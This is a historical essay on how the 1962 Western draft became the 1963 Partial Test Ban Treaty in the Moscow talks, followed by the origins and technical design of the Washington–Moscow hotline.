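In his April 1959 offer, made in a letter to Khrushchev, Eisenhower suggested putting the treaty into effect in phases, starting with the atmosphere, while negotiators kept working on underground and outer space tests. In *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, reminded the president that he had already approved an atmospheric ban as a fallback, and argued for proposing it on the first day of the resumed talks. Herter enclosed a draft letter to Macmillan that described the offer as possibly "the only effective way to test the real Soviet position on the veto". If the Soviets wanted a ban but disliked foreign inspectors, they could now have part of one without automatic inspections.

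Khrushchev turned it down ten days later. He also took up Macmillan's suggestion of a fixed number of inspections each year. Eisenhower replied on 5 May that he would explore this if the number bore some relation to the scientific facts, and he renewed the offer of an atmospheric ban. Over the next four years, the governments spent far more effort on the size of the inspection quota than on the smaller treaty.

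Kennedy and Macmillan repeated the atmospheric offer on 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but removed the control system. Eisenhower's version would have required a simplified international control network, partly because he wanted practice in running one. Under the new offer, each government would monitor the others itself. Khrushchev refused again. Jacobson and Stein write that until June 1963 the Soviet Union never considered a partial ban without an unpoliced moratorium on underground tests.

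The Soviet draft of 28 November 1961 had this combination. Time's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum* describes it as four paragraphs long, with no provision for inspection. Speaking of the Western draft from April, Tsarapkin said it was "now necessary to have quite another approach". British negotiator Joseph Godber later called the Soviet draft a very big move backward, because the Soviet government had previously accepted some compulsory inspection.

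But the draft also brought the two sides closer on the three environments, since both had now proposed to ban atmospheric tests and rely on their own instruments to detect them. They differed mainly over the underground moratorium. Godber said "Once bitten, twice shy" in refusing another one, because the Western governments had observed an unpoliced moratorium for nearly three years until the Soviet Union ended it.

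### Two drafts on the same day

The eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee proposed a compromise in a memorandum on 16 April 1962. They suggested building a control system from existing national stations, with an international commission of scientists to look into suspicious events. They left unclear whether a government would have to admit inspectors, and each side could claim that the memorandum supported its position.

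On 25 July the Brazilian delegate pointed out that the nuclear powers disagreed mainly about underground tests, and suggested that the Committee concentrate on the atmosphere and outer space. By early August all eight governments had endorsed a partial ban, with varying enthusiasm. In Washington the Committee of Principals, the group of senior officials who settled test ban policy, approved a draft partial ban on 1 August. They meant to keep it in reserve, but changed their minds because the Soviet Union had already reacted badly to an outline of the new comprehensive draft and the eight governments supported a partial ban. The text was available only because officials had cleared it before they had any firm plan to use it.

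The American and British delegations submitted both drafts on 27 August. The comprehensive one, ENDC/58, was a shortened version of the draft of April 1961. An International Scientific Commission of fifteen states would run the control system and decide most matters by simple majority. Each side would have four seats, and non-aligned countries would have seven. Member governments could send whomever they liked, scientists or not.

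The most important change concerned the detection stations. Under the 1961 draft, an international body would have set up and staffed them all. Under the new draft, nationals of each country would run most of the stations on its territory, including new ones that the commission paid for, with international observers present. Godber spoke of needing only a "handful" of new stations in the Soviet Union.

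On-site inspection remained compulsory. An executive officer would use criteria in the treaty to certify which tremors were unidentified. Data from stations in the country where a tremor occurred could make it eligible for inspection but could not be used to rule out an inspection, so that a government could not clear itself. The United States or Britain would then choose which certified tremors in the Soviet Union to inspect, and the Soviet Union would choose among those in the United States and Britain. The draft left the annual quota of inspections blank. Dean estimated 50 to 75 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and Godber said that the quota would be a "double handful at most".

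Dean offered several concessions to make these visits tolerable. The inspectors could fly in Soviet planes with Soviet pilots, on routes that the Soviet government chose. They would have to stay within the designated area and accept limits on cameras and binoculars. The draft barred nationals of the inspected country from the team but no longer required any Americans or Britons, so a team might consist entirely of people from non-aligned states. The Burmese delegate proposed going further and letting the commission choose which events to inspect. The Western governments refused because they expected to use their own intelligence to pick the most suspicious ones.

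Even with all this, the system could have missed some tests. Nitze, the assistant secretary of defense, told senators that the Soviet Union could test bombs of up to two or three kilotons in loose soil, or well above ten kilotons in a large cavity, with some confidence of escaping seismic detection. He added that scientists could study most of the important weapons principles with explosions under three kilotons.

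### The August 1962 draft

The partial draft, the United Kingdom and United States' *Draft treaty* (1962), is four pages long and has a preamble and six articles. The preamble expresses confidence that a partial ban would make a comprehensive one easier.

The main article commits each party not to test in the atmosphere, above it or at sea, and not to cause, encourage or take part in such tests by others. It also bans explosions elsewhere that spread radioactive debris across a border, a clause kept in the 1963 treaty. The draft did not let parties collect samples over each other's territory, so the border condition limited the ban to tests that the others could reliably detect. The clause would also stop a government from covering a bomb with a thin layer of dirt and calling the test underground. But many properly buried explosions leak, and the drafters did not want to outlaw those if the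 debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

A second article allowed a party to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, if all three nuclear powers agreed or if it followed rules in an annex that the two governments had yet to present. Negotiators dropped the article during the Moscow talks.

The withdrawal article was the most elaborate. Dean listed three grounds for leaving: another party had broken the treaty, a country outside it had tested, or a test had occurred and no one could tell who was responsible. In the last two cases, the test also had to endanger the withdrawing party's security. That party would first have to request a conference and explain its reasons there. It could give notice once the conference was over or 60 days had passed, and would then have to wait at least another 60 days before leaving. Jacobson and Stein write that the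 drafters wanted to make withdrawal "sticky", and that the delay roughly matched the time a government would need to prepare its own tests in reply. They also see a danger for the West. If the Soviet Union had cheated and the evidence was ambiguous, the United States would have had to argue its case before a large group of governments, many of which might have cared more about saving the treaty.

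The other three articles covered amendments, signature and entry into force, and the official languages. An amendment would need the approval of two-thirds of the parties, including all three nuclear powers. The draft left room for a date for testing to stop, an idea from the Mexican delegate, Luis Padilla Nervo. It did not forbid preparations for testing. Kennedy had demanded a ban on them in 1961, after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, but his officials had since decided that being ready to test again was a better deterrent than such a ban.

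There was no control organisation, although American officials knew that their own instruments would miss some violations. The United States did not yet have satellites to detect tests in deep space, and it had decided against paying for the underwater microphones that would best detect tests at sea. It would probably miss an atmospheric test of under one kiloton inside the Soviet Union, and it could not positively identify a test in a Soviet lake without visiting the site. The officials included lakes in the ban anyway, reasoning that the United States would never want to test in Lake Michigan and the Soviet Union might feel bound. They would not accept such a gap for underground tests, because they thought those tests could produce important new weapons.

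The obligation in the short draft came from the comprehensive draft, with the list of environments added, and had originally been copied from the first article of the 1961 draft. The commitment in the 1963 treaty about tests at any place under a party's "jurisdiction or control", as printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, therefore goes back to the Geneva conference. The articles on the control organisation went unused, and the conference's 353 meetings contributed about one article and some formal clauses to the text of the treaty that the governments signed. The conference's failure may also have helped, because it gave both sides a reason to consider a ban that needed no organisation.

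### Dean's forecast and the Soviet answer

Dean presented the two drafts to the three-power sub-committee on the afternoon of 28 August. He said that he would prefer to sign the comprehensive treaty, but that the partial one was simple and "would not take long to negotiate", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962). He was promoting his own government's proposal, and he added later in the speech that the governments had to be determined to do it. The Moscow talks later showed that his forecast was good under that condition.

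The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, who was chairing, rejected both drafts at the same meeting. He called the demand for compulsory inspection unjustified and said the West was making it for military and political reasons. He argued that national stations had recorded every test so far and that neither side had accused the other of secret testing during the moratorium. These points were weaker than they sound, because governments could know only of the tests that somebody had noticed. Godber also pointed out that recording a tremor was different from identifying it as an explosion.

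Kuznetsov objected to the partial draft because it would legalise underground tests. To show how much these tests mattered, he quoted Dean, who had told the Committee eleven days earlier that small underground explosions could lead to new tactical weapons and even entirely new types of bomb. Dean had said this to explain why he could not accept an unpoliced moratorium. Kuznetsov used it to argue that the West wanted a loophole for continuing the arms race, and he warned that the Soviet Union would then have to keep testing too.

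Godber replied that the draft would not change the legal status of underground tests. He compared the four environments to four unmarried mothers and said that arranging weddings for three would do the fourth no harm. Kuznetsov said the analogy might be useful for other purposes. Godber asked him to take a few more days and said he could not bring himself to accept a refusal at that stage. Kuznetsov confirmed what he had said, and the meeting ended.

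The non-aligned delegations were more receptive, but most of their suggestions would have added an underground moratorium to the partial draft. The Western delegates rejected this just as firmly when it was called "a voluntary restraint" instead of a moratorium. That autumn the United States and Britain submitted a resolution to the UN General Assembly with a paragraph endorsing a three-environment ban as an interim step if a comprehensive ban proved impossible. They deleted that paragraph just before the committee vote to get a majority for the rest of the resolution.

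## How the August 1962 draft became a treaty in ten days

When the Moscow talks turned to the treaty text on 16 July 1963, Gromyko objected to only two of the six articles in the August 1962 draft, one allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and the other dealing with withdrawal. By the next afternoon the delegations had an almost complete text of the basic ban. They spent most of the remaining time on the terms of withdrawal, a non-aggression pact that the Soviet government wanted, and how to treat governments that one side did not recognise.

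### Two drafts in Khrushchev's office

Harriman had to defend the draft before he reached Moscow. At a meeting in London on 12 July, Hailsham questioned its articles on peaceful explosions and withdrawal, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 233 from London, July 12*. Harriman insisted on presenting the text their governments had already agreed. Hailsham gave way and acknowledged that his instructions were to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on a three-environment ban. *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Harriman, 1963) reports that Macmillan promised the same day to have Hailsham support the American position on any disputed point. In practice, only the American and Soviet delegations had to reach agreement at the three-party talks.

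On 15 July Khrushchev ruled out even a single on-site inspection and handed his visitors two Soviet drafts, one for a three-environment ban and one for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He asked whether they wanted to read the drafts first or sign them unread. Harriman handed over copies of the August 1962 draft in case Gromyko had forgotten it. According to Harriman, Gromyko pointed out the article on peaceful explosions to Khrushchev, and Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, noted that the draft did not mention France.

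The Soviet draft mentioned France, which was testing its own bombs and had no delegation in Moscow. Harriman and Hailsham said they could not negotiate for the French. Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference but reserved the right to reconsider the Soviet position if France stayed outside the treaty.

### The first reading

Gromyko went through the Western draft on 16 July. He accepted the clause on debris that crosses borders, the promise not to help others test, the founders' veto over amendments and the provision for entry into force after ratification. He thought the wording would be easy once the three governments agreed on substance. He objected to the article on peaceful explosions because the treaty already left out underground tests, and he thought the public would value it less with a second exception. He also expected a withdrawal article to make a bad impression.

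Hailsham noticed that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests, which would have let a government set off a bomb in the atmosphere and call it a peaceful explosion. Harriman agreed that if the negotiators dropped the article on peaceful explosions, the basic ban would have to cover all nuclear explosions.

A drafting committee met at eleven the next morning. Tsarapkin brought five colleagues, Adrian Fisher of ACDA brought two Americans, and Britain sent one official. When the heads of delegation met at three, the committee had a text of Article I and disagreed only about a cross-reference to the article on peaceful explosions, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. The heads found the text satisfactory, as Harriman and Fisher reported in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*.

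The table compares the August 1962 draft with the treaty. A depositary is a government that keeps the original treaty and receives other states' ratifications.

| Provision | August 1962 draft | Soviet position in Moscow | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ban | No weapon tests in the atmosphere, above it or at sea | Agreed, but wanted wording that covered inland waters | No nuclear explosions of any kind in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water |
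| Debris across borders | Bans explosions elsewhere if debris leaves the testing state's territory | Accepted on 16 July; asked for an addition on 19 July | Same rule, plus a sentence about a future comprehensive ban |
| Helping others to test | Forbidden | Accepted on 16 July | Forbidden, for all nuclear explosions |
| Peaceful explosions | Allowed if all three founders agree, or under an annex that nobody had tabled | Rejected | No article, so the ban applies |
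| Withdrawal | Three grounds, a conference and two waiting periods | Rejected; offered its own wording on 18 July | "Extraordinary events" and three months' notice |
| Amendments | Two-thirds of the parties, including all three founders | Accepted the veto; resisted a simple majority until 22 July | A simple majority, including all three founders |
| Ratification | Required before entry into force | Accepted on 16 July | Required before entry into force |
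| Depositaries | Apparently left open | Offered to serve, but did not insist | All three founders |
| Preamble | Confidence that a partial ban would make a comprehensive one easier | Wanted a reference to general and complete disarmament | An American text built largely from the Soviet draft |

On 19 July Gromyko handed over a complete treaty text that combined passages from both drafts and supplied the final wording on underwater explosions. American officials had meant the ban to cover lakes, but the committee's agreed text named only territorial and high seas. The words "not to carry out" in the final Article I probably also came from the Soviet side, because they do not appear in the committee's text of 17 July.

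The preamble took longer than its importance deserved. The Soviet government wanted it to name general and complete disarmament (the abolition of national armed forces and their weapons) as the parties' main aim. Harriman replied that any such reference should also mention stronger institutions for keeping the peace, as an American–Soviet statement of 1961 had done. Gromyko disliked the addition. On 19 July the Americans offered a new preamble made from parts of the original Soviet draft. Harriman and Fisher quote it in *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19*, and it matches the treaty's preamble almost word for word.

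The Americans also considered having no article on the official languages. They feared that an article would offend France equally whether it left out French or included it without France as a party. The Soviet delegation insisted on an article, and the treaty names English and Russian.

### Peaceful explosions in exchange for a way out

The American government wanted a withdrawal clause largely because China was trying to build a bomb. Harriman told Gromyko that he would feel differently about the clause if the Soviets could assure him that China would join the treaty, which Gromyko could not do. The Soviets had a similar concern about France but preferred to keep it out of the text. Hailsham conceded that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. As a lawyer, though, he thought it better to write down the circumstances for withdrawal in advance, and he warned that without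 a clause a party might leave suddenly.

Harriman also argued that if the treaty had no withdrawal clause, the Senate would probably attach its own reservations, and the Soviet Union might find some of them distasteful.

Instructions of 16 July, quoted in a note to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, had already approved his plan to trade the article on peaceful explosions for an adequate withdrawal clause. Governments might later amend the treaty to allow such explosions. On 17 July Washington suggested that he first try to keep the half of the article that allowed peaceful explosions with the consent of all three founders, but he had already tried and failed. The same day, Gromyko asked whether the United States would drop the article. Harriman said he believed it could, if Gromyko accepted a withdrawal clause.

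The Americans gave up little with this concession. The half of the article that Harriman had tried to save would have required Soviet consent for every American peaceful explosion, while under the treaty the United States would need an amendment, which takes Soviet consent and a majority of all the parties. The Americans asked for a simple majority instead of two-thirds to make such amendments easier for Plowshare, their programme for peaceful nuclear explosions. On 22 July Harriman stated for the record that any party could propose an amendment, and mentioned a possible canal across Panama and Soviet plans to reverse the flow of a river. Gromyko agreed to consider a request without promising to approve it, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

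The United States may not have needed to make any concessions. On 18 July McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, argued that the Soviets wanted a treaty and would accept American terms if the delegation waited, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. Before the president arrived, someone had remarked that the delegation in Moscow had "pact fever". Bundy was only partly right, because the Soviet government accepted a withdrawal clause but never the American wording. The telegrams record what Gromyko told the Americans but don't show what his instructions allowed.

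### From "duration" to "extraordinary events"

Harriman began on 17 July by offering the clause under a new name, "duration". It opened with the expectation that the treaty would last indefinitely and that all states would join. A party could reconsider its position if another party broke the treaty or if an outside state did something the treaty forbade. It would have to consult the other parties and give at least 60 days' notice, and it could give that notice only between 60 and 120 days after the event. The new clause dropped the conference in the August 1962 draft. Gromyko replied that the substance had not changed.

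The next day he offered a Soviet clause, on the understanding that the Americans would drop the provision on peaceful explosions. The clause did not mention violators, and he described withdrawal as an exercise of every state's sovereignty, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. A party could leave because of "extraordinary circumstances", even if these were unrelated to nuclear tests.

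George Ball doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with such a clause, since senators would conclude that the commitment meant nothing. He added that the Soviet Union had given a similar reason for resuming tests in 1961. The United States wanted to be able to leave if China tested a bomb, without letting the Soviet Union leave whenever it liked.

On 19 July Harriman therefore proposed to replace the phrase "extraordinary circumstances" with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments. He also asked for a time limit, so that no party could use an old explosion as an excuse. In return he confirmed that the United States would drop the article on peaceful explosions. He told Gromyko that he could not accept the Soviet wording and hinted that the talks might fail over it. Gromyko said this was no way to negotiate. Hailsham asked whether he would object to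 any mention of a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation. "Yes, indeed!" said Gromyko, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. He thought broader wording would cover explosions and that everyone would understand it that way.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk supported Harriman's refusal. He wrote in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the Soviet version would let a party cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice "for any reason whatever". He suggested that the American lawyers calm things down by distinguishing power from right. A state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are in danger, but in the American view it has a right to do so only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty provides for withdrawal. Gromyko thought that sovereignty already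 gave states this right, so a clause would only add doubt about the treaty.

Gromyko offered a compromise on 20 July, under which the circumstances would have to be "related to the contents of the treaty". Harriman sent the phrase to Washington, where senior officials met the next day. John McCone, by now the director of the CIA, said a clause tied to the treaty's content was acceptable with 60 to 90 days' notice, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

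On 22 July Harriman proposed keeping the Russian text and changing only the English translation. "Contents" became "subject matter", and "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events". Gromyko agreed, which ended the argument over withdrawal.

The final withdrawal clause is closer to the Soviet version than to the American one, and it keeps very little of the 1962 article, which was meant to make leaving slow and awkward. A party withdraws "in exercising its national sovereignty" and decides for itself whether events justify it. The Americans got an explicit clause and a requirement that the events relate to the subject of the treaty. They gave up the requirement of a nuclear explosion, the time limit and the duty to consult.

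### Changes to wording already agreed

In his composite text, Gromyko also reopened the clause on debris, which he had accepted three days earlier. He wanted to add that a future comprehensive ban would cover underground explosions that leaked across borders. Hailsham called the new language unintelligible. Gromyko explained that these explosions were "half underground and half atmospheric" and that he wanted the treaty to make clear how governments would deal with them later. Harriman suspected that the purpose was propaganda. He argued that one treaty should not settle the contents of another and that officials in Washington had studied each phrase at length, according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*.

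The Western delegations wrote a substitute during a recess on 22 July, and the Soviets accepted it with minor changes. Under the substitute, the clause is "without prejudice" to a treaty banning all tests, including those underground. On 21 July, McCone had urged that the text not refer to underground tests.

The prepared wording saved time mainly because Harriman could agree to it on the spot. He had to refer new language to Washington, which took a day to answer on the Soviet withdrawal clause of 18 July and two days on the compromise of 20 July. But the months of preparation also made the Americans reluctant to change their own text. Hailsham, by contrast, had no objection in principle to the addition on debris, and said he could sign either side's version of two other articles.

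Once the Americans were ready to drop the article on peaceful explosions, they needed Article I to cover them, so the drafting committee in Moscow banned "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. In Washington, Ball worried on 23 July that critics would read this phrase as a ban on using nuclear weapons in war. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought correcting it would be worth two more days of talks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for 24 July. The delegation replied that correcting the phrase would do more harm than leaving it in.

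On 25 July Harriman finally told Gromyko that the treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in self-defence. Harriman reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that Gromyko "looked baffled". Gromyko answered that the treaty dealt with tests, and the phrase stayed in the text.

### The non-aggression pact

Gromyko raised the non-aggression pact on six of the eight days from 16 to 23 July. The August 1962 draft did not help resolve this issue. Harriman and Hailsham answered each time that their governments had sent them to negotiate a test ban and that they could not commit NATO's thirteen other members.

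When Harriman did discuss the substance, on 17 July, he found parts of the Soviet draft acceptable but wanted to add a promise not to interfere with access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. The American and British delegations had agreed on this condition in London. Gromyko said he was greatly disappointed. Five days later he said that linking the pact to access would mean burying it, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*.

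Gromyko repeatedly asked for the test ban treaty and the non-aggression pact to be signed at the same time. When he presented his composite treaty on 19 July, he assumed the pact would be agreed alongside it, and called the pact the main difficulty in the negotiations. On 22 July Hailsham suggested a paragraph about the pact for the closing communiqué, but Gromyko complained that the wording cast doubt on whether the pact was worth discussing.

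The next day the three men met privately, and Gromyko asked whether the American and British governments were prepared to keep discussing the pact and seek an understanding. Harriman and Hailsham said yes. Gromyko then told them that his government would no longer make one signature depend on the other, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*.

They still had to agree on the paragraph's wording. Harriman felt he should compromise because the Soviets had dropped the link. Kennedy told him to insist on language that did not commit the United States to achieving a pact, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for 23 July. Washington expected the Soviets to sign the test ban anyway. In the final communiqué, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, the three governments agreed to inform their allies and consult them about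 continuing the discussions "with the purpose of achieving agreement satisfactory to all participants".

The pact probably did not prolong the talks much, because the delegations did not agree on most of the treaty text until 22 July, the day before Gromyko gave way on the pact. If he had not, the pact could have prevented the treaty.

### Which governments could join

On 23 July Harriman thought they could initial the treaty the next day, but one problem remained. The treaty was open to all states, and the founders disagreed about which governments represented states. The United States recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan as the government of China, and did not recognise Communist China or East Germany. The Soviet Union took the opposite view in all three cases.

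The Americans had noticed the problem by 19 July. They left the accession article alone because the Soviets had already accepted it. They also expected the three depositaries to help, since a government could deposit its documents with a founder that recognised it and ignore the others. But on 24 July Gromyko made a statement about Chiang that alarmed Washington. The next morning Harriman sent Gromyko a letter proposing a procedure for unrecognised governments. In his reply, Gromyko rejected Chiang's right to join.

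Harriman said that if the Americans kept this reply, his government's position in the Senate would be impossible, and both men took their letters back. Gromyko saw the American letter as an attempt to get the Soviet Union to recognize Chiang indirectly. He explained that his government had no diplomatic relations with Franco's Spain but accepted that Franco's government existed, whereas it did not accept even that Chiang's did.

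He offered instead an oral understanding that the Soviet Union would refuse Chiang's documents but would not publicly dispute an American decision to accept them. Harriman reserved the same right for the United States towards governments that it did not recognise. Hailsham, who had not seen Harriman's letter before it went out, said he was angry. He expected to lose another 24 hours while Harriman consulted Washington.

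Carl Kaysen, a White House aide on the delegation, suggested telephoning. The hotline would not open for another five weeks, so Soviet officials placed an ordinary call from the palace where the delegations were meeting. The New York operator said there was no such person as Bundy, and Kaysen had to ask for the White House switchboard. He read the understanding to Bundy twice. Bundy consulted Kennedy, who was on another line with Macmillan, and replied, "Okay—when will you initial it?", according to *Harriman’s Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25*. Harriman returned to the meeting and asked Gromyko for the copies.

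The disagreement over recognition continued after the signing. In August Britain refused to accept a Soviet notice that East Germany had signed, according to The Press's *TEST-BAN SIGNING* (1963). Chiang's government signed on 23 August and deposited its ratification on 18 May 1964, according to an American depositary note reproduced by UNODA.

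## The hotline proposals of 1958 to 1963

The hotline needed much less preparation than the test ban. When American and Soviet diplomats began detailed talks on it in May 1963, they had little more than a few short proposals for fast communication between heads of government. People inside and outside the American government had suggested a direct link for years, with little result before the missile crisis.

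### A thriller, a strategist and a Sunday magazine

The idea of a hotline grew out of a fear that nuclear war might start by accident or surprise. In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack. In 1958, at Western initiative, a Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack met in Geneva but ended without conclusive results. FAS includes the conference in the background to the hotline but credits it only with stimulating technical research. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), someone proposed a link as early as 1958, without success.

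In 1958 Peter George published *Red Alert*, a thriller about an American general who sends his bombers against the Soviet Union without authority. In the novel the president can call his Soviet counterpart directly. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied nuclear strategy, bought forty copies and sent them to colleagues. Early in 1961, while heading a government committee on accidental war, he was amazed to learn that no secure direct line existed. The two countries had only commercial telephone and telegraph connections, which a nuclear explosion would cut. Schelling thought the need was so obvious that everybody must have assumed somebody else had dealt with it. He wanted a link both to help prevent war and to let the two governments communicate to stop a war that neither had intended.

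*Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990), a US Army War College study, describes how the hotline idea entered the State Department. Schelling took it to Henry Owen, a policy planner, who convinced Gerard Smith, the director of the planning staff, and Smith became a strong advocate. Thacher places this in 1961, but Smith left that post on 20 January 1961, according to the State Department's *Gerard Coad Smith*. Either Schelling approached Owen before 1961, or Smith did most of his arguing after leaving the job.

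Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, a magazine carried by many American Sunday newspapers, led the public campaign. On 20 March 1960 he published an open letter asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a telephone line, open day and night, with interpreters standing by. He wanted them to discuss it in Moscow that June, on a visit that was cancelled after the U-2 incident. Later that year he addressed editorials to the presidential candidates, Kennedy and Richard Nixon, and suggested the Strategic Air Command's internal "red telephone" system as a model, according to This Day in Quotes' *The origins of the Cold War term "hot line"*. Thousands of readers wrote in support. Thacher writes that Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev all publicly backed the idea.

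### The case against a direct line

The CIA memorandum *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (April 1961) sets out the arguments for and against a hotline. The analysts thought a link would be most useful if a missile or bomber escaped control. The government responsible could warn the other, which would probably believe the warning because nobody would start a surprise attack with a single weapon and a telephone call. The other side could then put its forces on alert instead of striking first in a panic.

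They were more doubtful about using the line to clear up a false alarm, because a leader who was launching an attack would offer the same assurances as one who was not. To get round this, a CIA draft of the memorandum suggested that the president say what he suspected and what precautions he was taking, without relying on Khrushchev's answer. Both versions also raised practical problems. A leader might be away from his capital, interpreters would need time, and he might not know why his own forces had done the thing that alarmed the other side.

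The analysts also expected political problems. Governments often keep their intentions vague on purpose in a crisis, and one side could use a link to demand explanations that the other did not want to give. They warned that the link might then cause more misunderstanding than it prevented. Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near Soviet territory. China would be suspicious, and the West German and French leaders, Konrad Adenauer and Charles de Gaulle, might see the link as a step towards decisions made without them.

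Some of the analysts' objections proved right. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller recounts that Henry Kissinger wrote of sending a message in the India–Pakistan crisis of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". But the two governments also used the line in 1967 while arranging a ceasefire. The analysts' objections were really to what leaders might say over the line.

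Other opponents were defending their own positions. Thacher writes that State Department officials feared the president would talk to the Soviet leader without telling them, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group, organised a letter-writing campaign against the link. Even after the administration accepted the idea, its supporters struggled to get officials to treat it as urgent.

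### Two sentences in a plan to abolish armies

In September 1961 Kennedy proposed an international commission to study the risks of war, including "failure of communication". The American disarmament outline of 18 April 1962 proposed fast communications among heads of government and with the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The proposal is two sentences long in the copy of the outline in Stevenson's *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962), and the second sentence leaves all the arrangements for later agreement.

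Those two sentences were part of a plan to disband every country's armed forces in three stages. In the first stage, the major powers would cut their main armaments by 30%, stop producing material for nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from a new international organisation. The communications link was part of the same stage, so it would have had to wait for a treaty covering all these measures.

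The Soviet draft disarmament treaty of March 1962 had no provisions on accidental war or surprise attack. On 16 July the Soviet government added some, including improved communications between heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. From then on the Soviet Union and the United States were formally proposing almost the same thing. But the Soviet government would not separate these measures from the rest of its disarmament programme, and the two governments disagreed about most of what such a programme should contain.

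A week later a reporter asked Kennedy whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. According to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, Kennedy said he had not done that and did not think communications were the problem: "The problem is that there is a difference of viewpoint." His own government had proposed better communications three months earlier, so his answer suggests he attached little importance to the proposal.

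### Letters that took half a day

The missile crisis began less than three months after that press conference. Khrushchev's letter with his first offer reached the American embassy in Moscow on 26 October at about 10 a.m. Washington time, and the embassy took almost eleven hours to send all of it to the State Department. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* puts the delay at about twelve hours, including decoding and translation. Time reported in April 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, so not every message was this slow.

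Kennedy's advisers liked the offer but went to bed without answering it. The next morning, while preparing a reply, they learned of Khrushchev's second letter, which added the demand about the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev had broadcast this letter on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow, according to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020). He used the radio again the next day to announce the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba. The two governments also passed messages through a reporter for the American network ABC, as *Beyond the Hotline* (Ury, 1985) describes.

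A faster line would not have stopped Khrushchev from raising his terms, though Kennedy might have accepted the first offer before the terms changed. The crisis gave both leaders a recent example of the problem Schelling and Gorkin had been describing. Thacher writes that it also won over allied governments, which removed one of the CIA's worries.

### The link on its own

On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The Americans warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response", and again proposed communications links. This time they said governments could adopt the measures separately.

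| Date | Proposal | Who would be connected | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 1960 | Gorkin's open letter | Eisenhower and Khrushchev | Nothing else |
| 18 April 1962 | American disarmament outline | Heads of government and the UN Secretary-General | A treaty on general and complete disarmament |
| 16 July 1962 | Soviet amendments | Heads of government and the UN Secretary-General | The rest of the Soviet disarmament programme |
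| 12 December 1962 | American working paper | Major capitals | Nothing else |
| 20 June 1963 | Memorandum | Washington and Moscow | Nothing else |

The Americans suggested reserving the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, but saw no need to list every situation in advance. The negotiators followed this advice, and the memorandum provides for a link "in time of emergency" without defining an emergency. The two governments first specified some of the occasions for using the link in 1971.

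The Soviet government took almost four months to answer, accepting the idea on 5 April 1963. Kennedy then wrote to thank Gorkin for his campaign.

### Nineteen sessions in Geneva

American and Soviet negotiators met nineteen times between 6 May and 20 June, by Thacher's count. Gorkin had imagined a telephone, but Time reported that Kennedy feared a few heated words by phone might lead to war. Written messages would give each side time to translate them and consult advisers, and would leave an exact record. The teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute, so a letter of about 3,000 words, like Khrushchev's of 26 October, would have taken some 45 minutes to send.

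Encryption was more delicate, because neither government wanted to show the other its best cipher machines or reveal what it knew about the other's. They chose a one-time tape system that needed no secret technology. A teleprinter represents each character as a pattern of five holes (1) or blanks (0) on paper tape. The cipher machine compares this pattern with the next five positions on a tape of random holes, called the key, and transmits a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. If a letter is 10100 and the key is 01101, the machine sends 11001. A machine at the other end with an identical key tape repeats the comparison and recovers 10100. Anyone who intercepts the message without the key learns nothing about its content except its length, provided the key is truly random and nobody uses it twice.

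The machines came from the Norwegian company STK. According to Crypto Museum, the two governments regarded it as neutral, although the American company ITT owned it. The Soviets insisted on making their own keys, so each government made the key tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital.

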